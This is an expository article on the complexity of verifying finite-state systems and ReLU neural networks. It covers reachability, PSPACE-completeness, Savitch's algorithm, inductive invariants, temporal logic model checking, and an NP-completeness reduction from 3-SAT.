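# The computational complexity of verifying finite-state and neural network systems

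## What verification asks of a finite system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers intended. Engineers apply it to chips, software and, more recently, neural networks. A proof covers every case, including those that nobody thought to test. Verification sometimes requires an enormous amount of computation, and computational complexity theory studies how much is unavoidable.

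No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop on an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Every physical computer has finite memory, however, and a simple method exists for finite machines. It is much harder to determine whether that method is practical for a machine of realistic size.

### A lock with three bits of memory

An electronic lock has three buttons: red, blue and close. Its code is red, blue, blue. Two bits of memory count correct presses in a row, from 0 to 3, and a third bit records whether the bolt is open or shut. A *state* is everything stored in a system's memory at one moment, so this lock has 2^3 = 8 states, including "counter 1, bolt shut". A *transition* is one step from a state to the next, here the effect of one press. While the bolt is shut, the right button raises the counter by one and any other button resets it to 0. The third right press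 also opens the bolt. While the bolt is open, red and blue do nothing, and close shuts the bolt and resets the counter. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in an allowed starting state, here "counter 0, bolt shut", and in which each state leads to the next by a transition.

The designer's main worry is that the bolt will open for someone who has not entered the code. The lock must therefore satisfy a *safety property*, a statement that something specified as bad never happens. Here, the property is that the bolt is never open while the counter reads 0, 1 or 2. A *specification* states precisely what the system must or must not do, and it may contain many such properties. *Reachability* is the question of whether a system, started in an allowed state or on an allowed input, can arrive at a given state or output. The lock is safe exactly when it cannot reach any of the three bad states.

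To check this, a search starts from "counter 0, bolt shut" and tries every button in each state it reaches. From the start, only red leads to a new state, counter 1. From counter 1, only blue leads to a new state, counter 2, and from there only blue does again, giving counter 3 with the bolt open. In that state, close leads back to the start and the other buttons change nothing. The search has now tried all twelve transitions from the four states it found. None of the four is a bad state, so the property holds for every run, however long.

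Suppose the specification also requires the bolt to be open whenever the last three presses were red, blue, blue. The lock fails this requirement when someone presses red, red, blue, blue, because the second red resets the counter and the door stays shut. That run is a *counterexample*, a run (or an input) that violates the specification. To find it by the same kind of search, the verifier needs a small monitor that tracks how much of the code the latest presses match. The monitor takes two more bits, which raises the number of states from 8 to 32. Each further bit doubles the number of states, and this exponential growth is called the *state-space explosion*.

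### Halting with finite and with unbounded memory

The lock waits for a user, but other systems run without further input. Suppose such a machine has n bits of memory and is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes its next state. It has at most 2^n states. If it has not halted after 2^n steps, it has passed through 2^n + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state has occurred twice. Whatever followed the first occurrence must also follow the second, so the machine is in a loop and will never halt. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for 2^n steps and checking whether it has stopped. This method takes a lot of time but little memory, since it needs only a copy of the machine's n bits and a step counter of about the same size.

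A lock that takes input may do something different when it returns to an earlier state, because the user may press another button. The verifier then has to search the whole map of states instead of following a single run. The search still ends because the map is finite.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper describes machines with an unlimited tape, which can run forever without repeating a state. For example, a machine that keeps writing a 1 and moving one square to the right never repeats a state, because its tape always holds one more 1 than before. Waiting for a repeat therefore cannot settle in general whether a machine halts, and it follows from Turing's work that no other method can either. The usual proof supposes that some program H correctly predicts, for every program, whether it halts. One can then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite, looping if H predicts that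 it halts and halting if H predicts that it loops. H is wrong about that program, so no such H exists. Some authors base their claim that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI on this theorem. The halting proof does not carry over to the finite method just described, because a checker of that kind for all n-bit machines needs more than n bits itself. A program that contains the checker is therefore too large to be one of the machines it has to check.

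A system of n bits has 2^n states, so the time needed to check them all grows exponentially with n. For n = 10 there are 1,024 states, which a laptop can check almost instantly. For n = 64 there are about 1.8 × 10^19, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. For n = 300, enough memory for about one short line of text, there are about 2 × 10^90 states, or roughly twenty billion for each atom in the observable universe. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, calculated the number of states for a machine with a million two-state parts and got a number about three hundred thousand digits long. He suspected that arguments based only on a machine being finite might not carry much weight.

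### Decision problems, reductions and classes

Running through every state is only one method, and complexity theory is the study of how good the best possible method could be. It deals mainly with *decision problems*. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about every member of an infinite collection of inputs, each called an *instance*. "Can this machine reach a bad state?" is a decision problem, and the lock with its three bad states is one instance of it. Theorists measure the resources a method needs, such as time or memory, as a function of the input's length, n. They consider the growth in resources manageable if it is *polynomial*, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is the standard example of unmanageable growth.

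A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation of one problem's instances into another's that preserves the answers. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match reduces to satisfiability, or SAT. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given logical formula true. The formula for a map has three variables for each country ("Chad is red", "Chad is green", "Chad is blue") and a condition that at least one of them is true. For each border and each colour, it also has a condition that the two neighbours do not both have that colour. A map with c countries and b borders therefore becomes a formula with c + 3b conditions. This formula is satisfiable exactly when the map has a colouring, so any fast method for SAT also gives a fast method for deciding whether a map can be coloured.

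A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Map colouring, SAT, this problem and tens of thousands of others all reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

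Seven classes matter for verification.

| Class | What its problems have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers in polynomial time | Given a full list of a machine's states and transitions, can it reach a bad state? |
| NP | Every yes answer has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time | Does some assignment make this formula true? |
| coNP | Every no answer has a certificate of that kind | Is this formula true under every assignment? |
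| PSPACE | An algorithm answers with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Two players take turns setting a formula's variables. Can the first always make it true? |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm answers in exponential time | Does this program halt within k steps, with k in binary? |
| NEXP | Every yes answer has a certificate, at most exponentially long, that one can check in exponential time | Do three colours suffice for a huge map that a small circuit generates? |
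| EXPSPACE | An algorithm answers with exponential memory | Do two text-search patterns match the same texts, if patterns may contain a "twice over" operator? |

Safety questions tend to resemble the coNP example, because one bad case refutes the claim, but there may be no equally short proof that the claim is true. In the P example, the input is the full list of states, which would be too long to write down for a 300-bit machine. When the input is instead a short program that generates the states, reachability is PSPACE-complete.

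### Proved and conjectured separations

P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and so on down the table to EXPSPACE. Like NP, coNP lies between P and PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME by the same repeated-state argument as before. A machine with polynomially many bits of memory has at most exponentially many states, so if it halts at all, it does so within exponential time.

Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXPTIME, NP from NEXP, and PSPACE from EXPSPACE. The proofs adapt Turing's diagonal argument. An algorithm with exponentially more time or memory can simulate each algorithm in the smaller class on some input and give the opposite answer, so no algorithm in the smaller class can solve the same problem. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that P differs from NP, NP from coNP and from PSPACE, PSPACE from EXPTIME, EXPTIME from NEXP, and NEXP from EXPSPACE. Since P differs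 from EXPTIME, PSPACE must differ from at least one of them, but nobody has shown which.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (satisfiability for formulas whose conditions involve three variables each) takes time exponential in the number of variables. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains why this does not settle P versus NP. A function such as 2^√n grows far more slowly than 2^n but still outgrows every polynomial. The new algorithms have different bounds, but the same reasoning applies. Researchers are still working out which older lower bounds have lost their support because they assumed the hypothesis.

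The second result came on 23 November, when both companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute polynomials. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it a major step but warns that algebraic circuits, which use only these operations, could be much weaker than ordinary ones. He finds no technique in the proof for separating the traditional classes. P versus PSPACE therefore looks open too. Proving the two equal would also prove P = NP, because NP lies between them, and proving them different would separate two traditional classes.

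Most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that his confidence fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. Experts disagree about how near a proof is. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson's feeling that one "is not far", whereas Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A hardness theorem with the proviso "unless P = NP" rests on a widely held belief, but a theorem that a problem is EXPTIME-complete needs no proviso, because it implies that no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem exists.

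### A family of instances and a single system

All these classes describe how the required time or memory grows over an infinite family of instances. For one fixed machine and one fixed property, the answer is either yes or no, so one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives it, and the difficulty is knowing which. The PSPACE-completeness of reachability therefore does not by itself imply that a given machine is hard to check. The lock, for example, is an instance of reachability, and checking it took twelve steps.

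A *worst-case* lower bound applies to some instances of a problem, but these may not be the ones people meet in practice. Computational Complexity notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers that work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could turn out to be true through an algorithm too slow to use. How often instances of hard problems are hard is a separate research question, which Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) connects with the study of why hardness is so difficult to prove.

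A large instance of an NP-complete problem can sometimes be solved exactly, but solving it does not make the general problem easier. The travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether a round trip through a set of places exists within a given distance, is NP-complete. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June of that year, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. On 20 May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer, the lower bound reached 855,597, which proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest possible.

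The Swedish tour also resembles verification in that one part of the work was much harder than the other. Anyone with the map could check the length of Helsgaun's route by adding up the distances, just as anyone can replay a counterexample. The other fourteen months went into proving that no shorter route exists, much as a safety proof must show that no counterexample exists. Evidence that a particular system is hard to verify has to come from something other than its complexity class, such as failed attempts to verify it with good tools.

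### Sound and complete verifiers

A *sound verifier* never declares a false property proved. A *complete verifier*, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample; this sense of "complete" is unrelated to NP-completeness. The exhaustive search of the lock was both sound and complete. A tool that saves memory by tracking the bolt and ignoring the counter is sound but incomplete. It must allow for any counter value while the bolt is open, including the three bad ones, so it can only report "unknown" even though the lock is safe. A tool that tries ten thousand random presses and then reports a proof of safety is unsound, because a faulty lock may fail only on a sequence that the tool never tried.

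Turing's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs with unbounded memory. Exhaustive search is such a verifier for finite machines, and the difficulty is how long the search can take. Builders of practical tools often give up completeness, or keep it in principle and accept that many runs will time out.

Soundness covers only the property as written and the system as modeled. The lock provably met its first specification, but that specification missed the fault that shuts out a user who presses red once too often. Anthropic attached the same caution to its machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, noting that a check of the formal proof does not establish that the formal statement captures the intended claim. The model of the lock includes only button presses, so its proof of safety does not cover a burglar with a drill.

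## Theorems on finite-state systems: why a short program can be hard to check

The lock was a single small device, but most systems that engineers verify have many parts. If a system has k parts with m states each, it has m^k states in total, because any state of one part can occur with any state of the others.

Adding components to a system causes the same state-space explosion as adding bits. For example, if a building has ten floors and 20 lifts, and only the position of each lift matters, a designer can describe each lift with ten states, or 200 in total. The building as a whole has 10^20 states, and searching them at a billion per second would take about 3,170 years. A twenty-first lift would add only ten states to the description but make the search ten times longer.

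If the lifts run independently and each can wait at any floor, a combination of positions is reachable exactly when each lift can reach its own position. Checking the 200 local states is then enough, which avoids the explosion. This no longer works if the lifts affect one another, for example through a dispatcher that answers each call with the nearest free lift. Where one lift can go then depends on where the others are, and the verifier may have to track combinations.

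### Listed graphs and succinct descriptions

Reachability is easy to check when the input lists every state and transition. A standard search marks each state when it first arrives there and follows each transition once, so its running time is linear in the size of the list. But a system with 10^20 states is too large to list. Designers instead write a *succinct description*, such as a program or circuit, which is exponentially shorter than the list of states it generates.

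*Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions* (2026) defines a succinct graph as a number N, the number of vertices, together with a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The circuit takes the binary labels of two vertices and outputs whether a link joins them. In verification, the vertices are states and the links are transitions. A system with 64 bits of state needs a circuit with 128 inputs, and a few hundred gates may be enough.

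The standard search is fast when the input lists every state and transition, but it can take exponential time when the input is a much shorter circuit that describes them. This shows only that one method is slow. A stronger result is that succinct reachability, the version with the circuit as input, is PSPACE-complete. The proof gives an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory and shows how to translate every other PSPACE problem into succinct reachability.

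### Savitch's algorithm

The standard search must record which states it has visited. For a system with 64 bits of state, that record would take about 2.3 billion gigabytes at one bit per state. In 1970 Walter Savitch found a method that uses very little memory because it recomputes information instead of storing it.

Suppose the algorithm must decide whether a system can get from state A to state B in at most N steps. If the system can, some state M lies about halfway along the route, with at most N/2 steps on either side (rounded up if N is odd). The algorithm tries each state as M in turn, checking whether the system can get from A to M and from M to B in at most N/2 steps each. It splits these checks in the same way until each covers at most one step. It then compares the two states and, if they differ, evaluates the circuit once.

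In the lock example, the algorithm might check whether "counter 0, bolt shut" can lead to "counter 3, bolt open" in at most four steps. It tries possible midpoints, most of which fail, and succeeds with "counter 2, bolt shut". The first half of that route splits again at "counter 1, bolt shut", and the second half is a single press of blue.

A route that never repeats a state has fewer than 2^n steps, so the algorithm can start with N = 2^n and reach single steps after n halvings. It reuses the memory from the first half of a route when it turns to the second, so at any moment it holds only one chain of nested questions, n deep. Each question requires storing three states of n bits, so the total is about 3n^2 bits, or about 1.5 kilobytes for n = 64. If there are many bad states, the algorithm tries each of them as B, using the same memory each time.

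The algorithm is very slow. It splits each question into two smaller ones for each of 2^n midpoints, so the number of one-step checks can reach (2 × 2^n)^n, or 2^(n^2 + n). For the three-bit lock that is 4,096 checks, compared with the twelve transitions tried by the search in the previous section. For 64 bits it is 2^4160, a number with 1,253 digits. The algorithm is therefore impractical for verifying chips, but it proves that reachability lies in PSPACE.

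The algorithm makes no guesses and always finishes, so we can reverse its answer to decide whether the system is safe. Deciding safety is therefore PSPACE-complete too. The opposite of any problem in PSPACE is also in PSPACE, whereas theorists expect NP and coNP to differ.

### A Turing machine written as update rules

For the other half of the proof, Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives an encoding short enough to follow in full. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. In STRIPS, an early planning language, a state is a set of true-or-false variables, and each action has preconditions and effects on those variables. If the goal is a bad state, planning is the same problem as reachability.

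A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head positioned at one square, and a control state. A fixed table determines what it does next. From the control state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next control state. For a problem in PSPACE, the tape needs only polynomially many squares. Bylander describes such a machine with four sorts of variable:

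- square i holds symbol x;
- the head is at square i in control state q;
- the machine is carrying out its table entry for q and x at square i;
- the machine has accepted its input.

Suppose that the table entry for control state A and symbol 0 is "write 1, move right, go to control state B". At square 5, three update rules reproduce this entry:

1. If the head is at square 5 in state A and the square holds 0, then the machine starts carrying out the entry, and "the head is at square 5 in state A" becomes false.
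2. If the machine is carrying out the entry and square 5 holds 0, then the square holds 1 instead.
3. If the machine is carrying out the entry and square 5 holds 1, then the head is at square 6 in state B, and the machine stops carrying out the entry.

Every other square and table entry gets similar rules, and further rules make "accepted" true when the machine halts in an accepting state. A machine with 100 squares, three symbols and ten control states has about 5 × 10^50 possible configurations, but it becomes a system of only 4,301 variables and at most 9,000 rules. A program can write out the rules in polynomial time, and the system reaches a state in which "accepted" is true exactly when the machine accepts its input.

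A fast method for reachability would therefore predict the result of every computation that uses polynomial memory. For example, to find which player wins the formula game in the table of classes, one could take a program that plays through every line of the game, encode it as rules, and use the method to check whether "accepted" ever becomes true.

The encoded machine takes no input while it runs, and at most one rule applies at any moment. The hardness therefore doesn't come from unpredictable users or from a choice among many actions, since the verifier has only one run to follow. (Questions about whether such a run halts within a stated number of steps return with computational irreducibility.)

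*Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) proves the same result for a circuit that computes each state's successor, with a start of all zeros and a target of all ones. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even though steps may run backwards as well as forwards. Backward steps don't help reach the target because every state has exactly one successor and the target's successor is itself, so any state connected to the target also leads forward to it.

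### Counters and long runs

A binary counter shows how a few rules can produce a very long run. It starts with n zeros and adds 1 at each step. It needs only one rule per bit, which flips the bit whenever all the bits to its right are 1. With three bits, the counter goes through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The only path from all zeros to all ones has 2^n − 1 steps, which for 64 bits would take the same 585 years as an exhaustive check.

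If the all-ones state is the bad one, this path is the only counterexample, so the obvious certificate, the run itself, is exponentially longer than the description of the system. The question is still easy to answer despite the length of the run, because anyone who recognises the rules as a counter knows that it will reach all ones. The evidence for hardness comes from the encoding of Turing machines, which covers systems whose behaviour nobody recognises.

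A system can count only if it can switch bits back off. Bylander proved that if actions can only make variables true, a shortest plan has no more steps than there are variables, and the problem is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. If every action has only positive preconditions (conditions that some variables be true) and changes a single variable, the problem is in P.

Planning is PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, because no rule in Bylander's encoding exceeds those limits. Bylander guessed that with one effect per action and a fixed limit on preconditions, the complexity would fall below PSPACE. Jonsson and colleagues refuted this in 2014 by proving that two preconditions and one effect are still enough for PSPACE-completeness (recounted in Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026, *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*).

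The complexity of the case with one precondition and one effect is open. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, but nobody has shown that it is in NP or that it is PSPACE-hard. If shortest plans always have polynomial length, it is in NP, because the plan can serve as the certificate. Edelkamp and colleagues used a SAT solver to find how long a shortest plan can be for any set of such actions. For five variables the maximum is 29 actions, while a path through all 32 states would have 31. For six variables it is 39 out of a possible 63, and proving this took about two weeks on one processor core. For seven they found a shortest plan of 50 actions out of a possible 127 but could not prove that 50 is the maximum. Growth looks slow in these three cases, but they are small and therefore weak evidence, and the general bound they proved is still exponential.

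### Inductive invariants

Now suppose that a 64-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, and that every odd value is bad. The counter passes through 2^63 values, so checking them at a billion per second would take about 292 years. But safety can be proved in two lines. The starting value, 0, is even. Adding 2 to an even value gives another even value, including when the counter overflows from its highest even value to 0, so the counter never reaches an odd value.

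"The value is even" is an *inductive invariant*, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Such a property holds in every reachable state, so if no bad state has it, the system is safe. The verifier doesn't have to list the states to establish this.

Some true statements about a system are not inductive. "The value is not 7" is always true of this counter, including at the start. But the step check fails because it must cover every state with the property, including the unreachable value 5, and 5 + 2 = 7. To prove that the counter never reaches 7, the verifier must find a stronger property that every step preserves, such as evenness. Finding one may take insight, although tools can now find many invariants automatically.

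Checking a proposed invariant, written as a short formula, is a much easier kind of problem than reachability. The verifier only has to check whether a single step can lead from a state with the property to a state without it. This is a SAT question, and the invariant passes if the answer is no, so the problem is in coNP. The check does not depend on how long the system runs.

Every safe system has at least one inductive invariant, namely "the state is reachable", but that invariant may have no short formula. A system with a huge number of states can still have a short invariant, as the even counter shows, but probably not all safe systems do. If they all did, one could decide safety by guessing a formula and checking it with a SAT solver. Every problem in PSPACE would then belong to a class only one level above NP, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

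### Succinct graphs in general

Like reachability, other graph problems can become harder when a circuit describes the graph. Hana Galperin and Avi Wigderson studied this effect, and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis generalised their results in 1986. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) summarises the general result. Under a mild technical condition, a problem that is complete for a class when the graph is listed in full becomes complete for an exponentially larger class when a circuit describes it. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) proves a similar jump for the formula game, from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete.

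| Problem | Complete for, with a full list as input | Complete for, with a succinct description |
|---|---|---|
| Can one vertex reach another? | NL | PSPACE |
| What does a circuit output on a given input? | P | EXPTIME |
| Do three colours suffice for a map? | NP | NEXP |
| Is a quantified formula true? | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |

NL is the class of problems that a machine that can guess can solve using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Reachability is in NL when the input lists the system's states, because the machine can guess a route one state at a time, remembering only the current state and the number of steps taken. A circuit with n bits of memory can have 2^n states, and naming one of them takes n bits. That is logarithmic in the length of the list but polynomial in the size of the circuit, so the same method uses polynomial memory when the input is the circuit.

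In the middle rows, the succinct problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, because P differs from EXPTIME and NP from NEXP. Reachability is in PSPACE, which has not been proved to differ from P. This uncertainty disappears if a program has only true-or-false variables but its procedures can call one another without limit, because reachability then becomes EXPTIME-complete. Such a program needs unlimited memory for its stack of unfinished calls, yet reachability remains decidable, so unlimited memory does not always make a problem undecidable.

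The hardness of succinct reachability also implies that some problems that look unrelated are hard. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) considers two circuits, one giving the probability of y for each x and the other the probability of x for each y, and asks whether a single joint distribution could produce both. The paper proves this problem PSPACE-hard by turning a succinct graph into a random walk, so that deciding compatibility also decides whether the graph contains a path.

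### Temporal logic

A specification may restrict whole runs of a system as well as individual states. For example, no single state can violate the requirement "every call for a lift is eventually answered". Engineers write such requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Model checking* is the problem of deciding whether every run of a system satisfies such a formula.

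A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) describes this result as well known. The result holds even when the input lists every state of the system, so the difficulty here comes from the formula.

The hardness proof again encodes a Turing machine. The system can be a small graph that produces any sequence of tape symbols. The formula contains the machine's table and requires each symbol to follow the table, given the symbols at and around the same square one snapshot earlier. If the tape has m squares, the formula can compare two snapshots by using "next" about m times, so it has polynomial length. A sequence that satisfies the formula is a complete record of an accepting computation, so the formula's negation holds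 on every run exactly when the machine does not accept.

Practical verifiers also use monitors, like the one that tracked the latest presses on the lock. A model checker turns the negation of the formula into a monitor, combines it with the system and looks for a run that the monitor accepts. For a requirement about "eventually", the counterexample is a path into a loop that the system can repeat for ever, such as a lift that shuttles between two floors while somebody waits on a third. The number of monitor states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but the checking time grows only linearly with the number of listed system states. Even so, if the formula has a dozen symbols and the system has a billion listed states, the number of system states is usually the bigger problem.

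Clarke and others also developed *computation tree logic*, which describes the possible futures branching from each state. Checking a formula in this logic takes time linear in the size of the graph if the graph is listed explicitly. This advantage disappears when the graph is described succinctly, because both logics can express "no bad state is reachable", and checking that property alone is then PSPACE-hard.

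### Unproved assumptions and worst cases

Reachability is intractable only if P differs from PSPACE, which is conjectured but unproved. If P = NP, checking a proposed invariant would take polynomial time, and so would finding one if a short one exists. Reachability in general could still be hard, because P = NP would not settle whether P equals PSPACE.

Even a proof that P differs from PSPACE would not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, which could be useful for moderate n. Sharper lower bounds need stronger conjectures, and theorists usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis until it was refuted. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. This is the conjecture that, for every fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT for formulas of length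 L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), up to a constant factor.

The algorithms that refuted the older hypothesis are consistent with this one. Their running time for n variables is 2 raised to the power c · n log log n / √(log n), where c is a constant. With base-2 logarithms and c = 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 97% of n, the exponent for trying every assignment. It falls far below n only for astronomically large formulas.

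Brunner and colleagues also prove that if 3-SAT reduces to another problem with little growth in size, a lower bound for 3-SAT carries over to that problem. 3-SAT reduces to reachability in this way, because one can build a system that lets its user choose a value for each variable and enters a bad state if those values make the formula true. So under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm solves reachability for every circuit of size L in time 2^(L^0.99).

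These are all worst-case bounds. The hard instances in the proofs are systems built to imitate arbitrary Turing machines, whereas engineers usually design a system so that they can understand why it works. Bylander found the theorems discouraging for planners meant to work in every domain, but he also cited his earlier proof that most planning instances are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. He expected research to move towards special-purpose problems with specialized algorithms. One of his examples is a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test in which a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly as blocks are added, but a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up.

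## Theorems on a single pass through a ReLU network

The systems in the previous section can be hard to check because a short description may generate a very long run. A feed-forward neural network has short runs because it passes numbers through a fixed sequence of layers only once. It is hard to verify because it has so many possible inputs.

Each unit in such a network multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed numbers called *weights*. It adds the results and a constant called a *bias*, then applies an *activation function* to the sum z. In a *ReLU network* this function is max(0, z), written ReLU(z), so a unit outputs a positive sum unchanged and otherwise outputs 0. The last layer usually outputs its sums without applying ReLU. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and three ReLU units: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The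 last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. The network therefore outputs the larger of its two inputs.

### Allowed inputs and forbidden outputs

An instance of the verification problem consists of a ReLU network, linear constraints that define the allowed inputs, and linear constraints that define the forbidden outputs. A linear constraint is a condition such as 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. The problem is to decide whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. Such an input is called a counterexample, and the network is safe if none exists. The weights and constants are fractions, but the inputs may be any real numbers.

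Local robustness fits this form. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits by giving each of the ten digits a score and choosing the highest, and it classifies a certain image as a 7. Local robustness requires the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.01. The input constraints keep each pixel within that range. To check that no such image is classified as a 3, the forbidden outputs are those in which the score for 3 is at least as high as the score for 7. The verifier repeats this check for each of the other eight digits.

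Bollig also lists fairness, for example that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision, and equivalence, meaning that a small network always agrees with the larger one it replaces. Many other requirements have no such formula. Bollig points out that if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need a network to recognise them.

The problem is decidable, even though a verifier cannot try all of the infinitely many real inputs. Bollig describes each unit by two cases, in which either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z. This turns the question into a formula about linear inequalities between real numbers, and algorithms exist that decide every such formula.

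### Guessing which units are active

A unit is *active* if its sum is positive and *inactive* if it outputs 0. An *activation pattern* specifies which units are active. Once we fix the pattern, each unit either copies its sum or outputs 0, so the network's output becomes a linear function of its input. The conditions for the pattern to occur are linear too. *Linear programming* can find an input that meets a list of linear constraints in polynomial time.

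For example, suppose both inputs of Bollig's network must lie between 0 and 1, and any output of 1.5 or more is forbidden. Its three units have eight possible activation patterns. Since x₂ is never negative, we can treat the second unit as active and the third as inactive, which leaves two patterns. If the first unit is active, the output is x₁, so a forbidden output would require x₁ to be both at most 1 and at least 1.5, which is impossible. If the first unit is inactive, the output is x₂ and the same contradiction follows, so the network is safe.

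This method shows that finding a violation is in NP, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The certificate is the activation pattern of a counterexample, which can be checked by solving one linear program. Deciding that a network is safe is the complementary problem, so it is in coNP. A safety proof by this method must rule out every activation pattern, and a network with k units has up to 2^k of them. That means up to about a million linear programs for 20 units, which a computer can manage, and up to about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units, which is the number of states of a 300-bit machine.

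A single pass through a ReLU network has only one step per layer, so a counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. Succinct reachability, by contrast, is PSPACE-complete, and its counterexamples can be exponentially long.

### A network that evaluates a formula

To show that the problem is NP-complete, we also need a reduction from a problem already known to be NP-complete. The usual choice is 3-SAT, whose formulas consist of conditions called *clauses*, such as "A or B or not C". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a reduction that uses four units for each clause. (The noise in the title is a subject for the next section.)

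The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation. If the variable's input is x, the literal's value is x or 1 − x respectively. Each clause gets these units:

- three literal units, one for each literal, which compute ReLU(value − 1/2) and enter the output with weight 2/3;
- one overflow unit, which computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three values, and enters the output with weight −1.

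When every input is 0 or 1, a true literal adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and a false one adds nothing. The overflow unit cancels the surplus from a second or third true literal.

| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Clause contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The network's output, g, is the sum of these contributions, so it equals one third of the number of true clauses.

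The inputs may also be fractions, and the reduction would fail if a fractional input could produce a higher output than every true-or-false assignment. If every input is 1/2, for example, the literal units output 0 and L is 1/2. The overflow unit then outputs 1/6, so each clause contributes −1/6, less than a false clause does.

For the general case, let D be the sum of the distances from each of a clause's three values to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A short calculation shows that the clause contributes exactly min(L, 1/3) − D/3. Now round every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going to 1. If the clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, and the formula shows that it cannot have contributed more before. If it is false after rounding, each of its values was being measured from 0, so L = D/3 and the clause contributed at most 0 before. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the highest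 output occurs at some true-or-false assignment. This gives Soltanalian's identity:

max g = (m − u*)/3

Here m is the number of clauses and u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

As an example, take the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)", with inputs a, b and c. The eight units contribute as follows:

- first clause: 2/3 × [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c − 1)/3)
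- second clause: 2/3 × [ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(1/2 − b) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((1 − a − b + c)/3)

If only A is true, each clause has exactly one true literal, A in the first and "not B" in the second. Each clause contributes 1/3, so the output is 2/3. The first clause is false only if all three variables are false, and the second only if A and B are true and C is false. The output is 1/3 for those two assignments and 2/3 for the other six. The fractional input a = 0.9, b = 0.2, c = 0.4 gives 0.1 for each clause, or 0.2 in total. Rounding it to 1, 0, 0 raises the output to 2/3. Since some assignment satisfies both clauses, u* is 0 and the identity gives the same maximum, 2/3.

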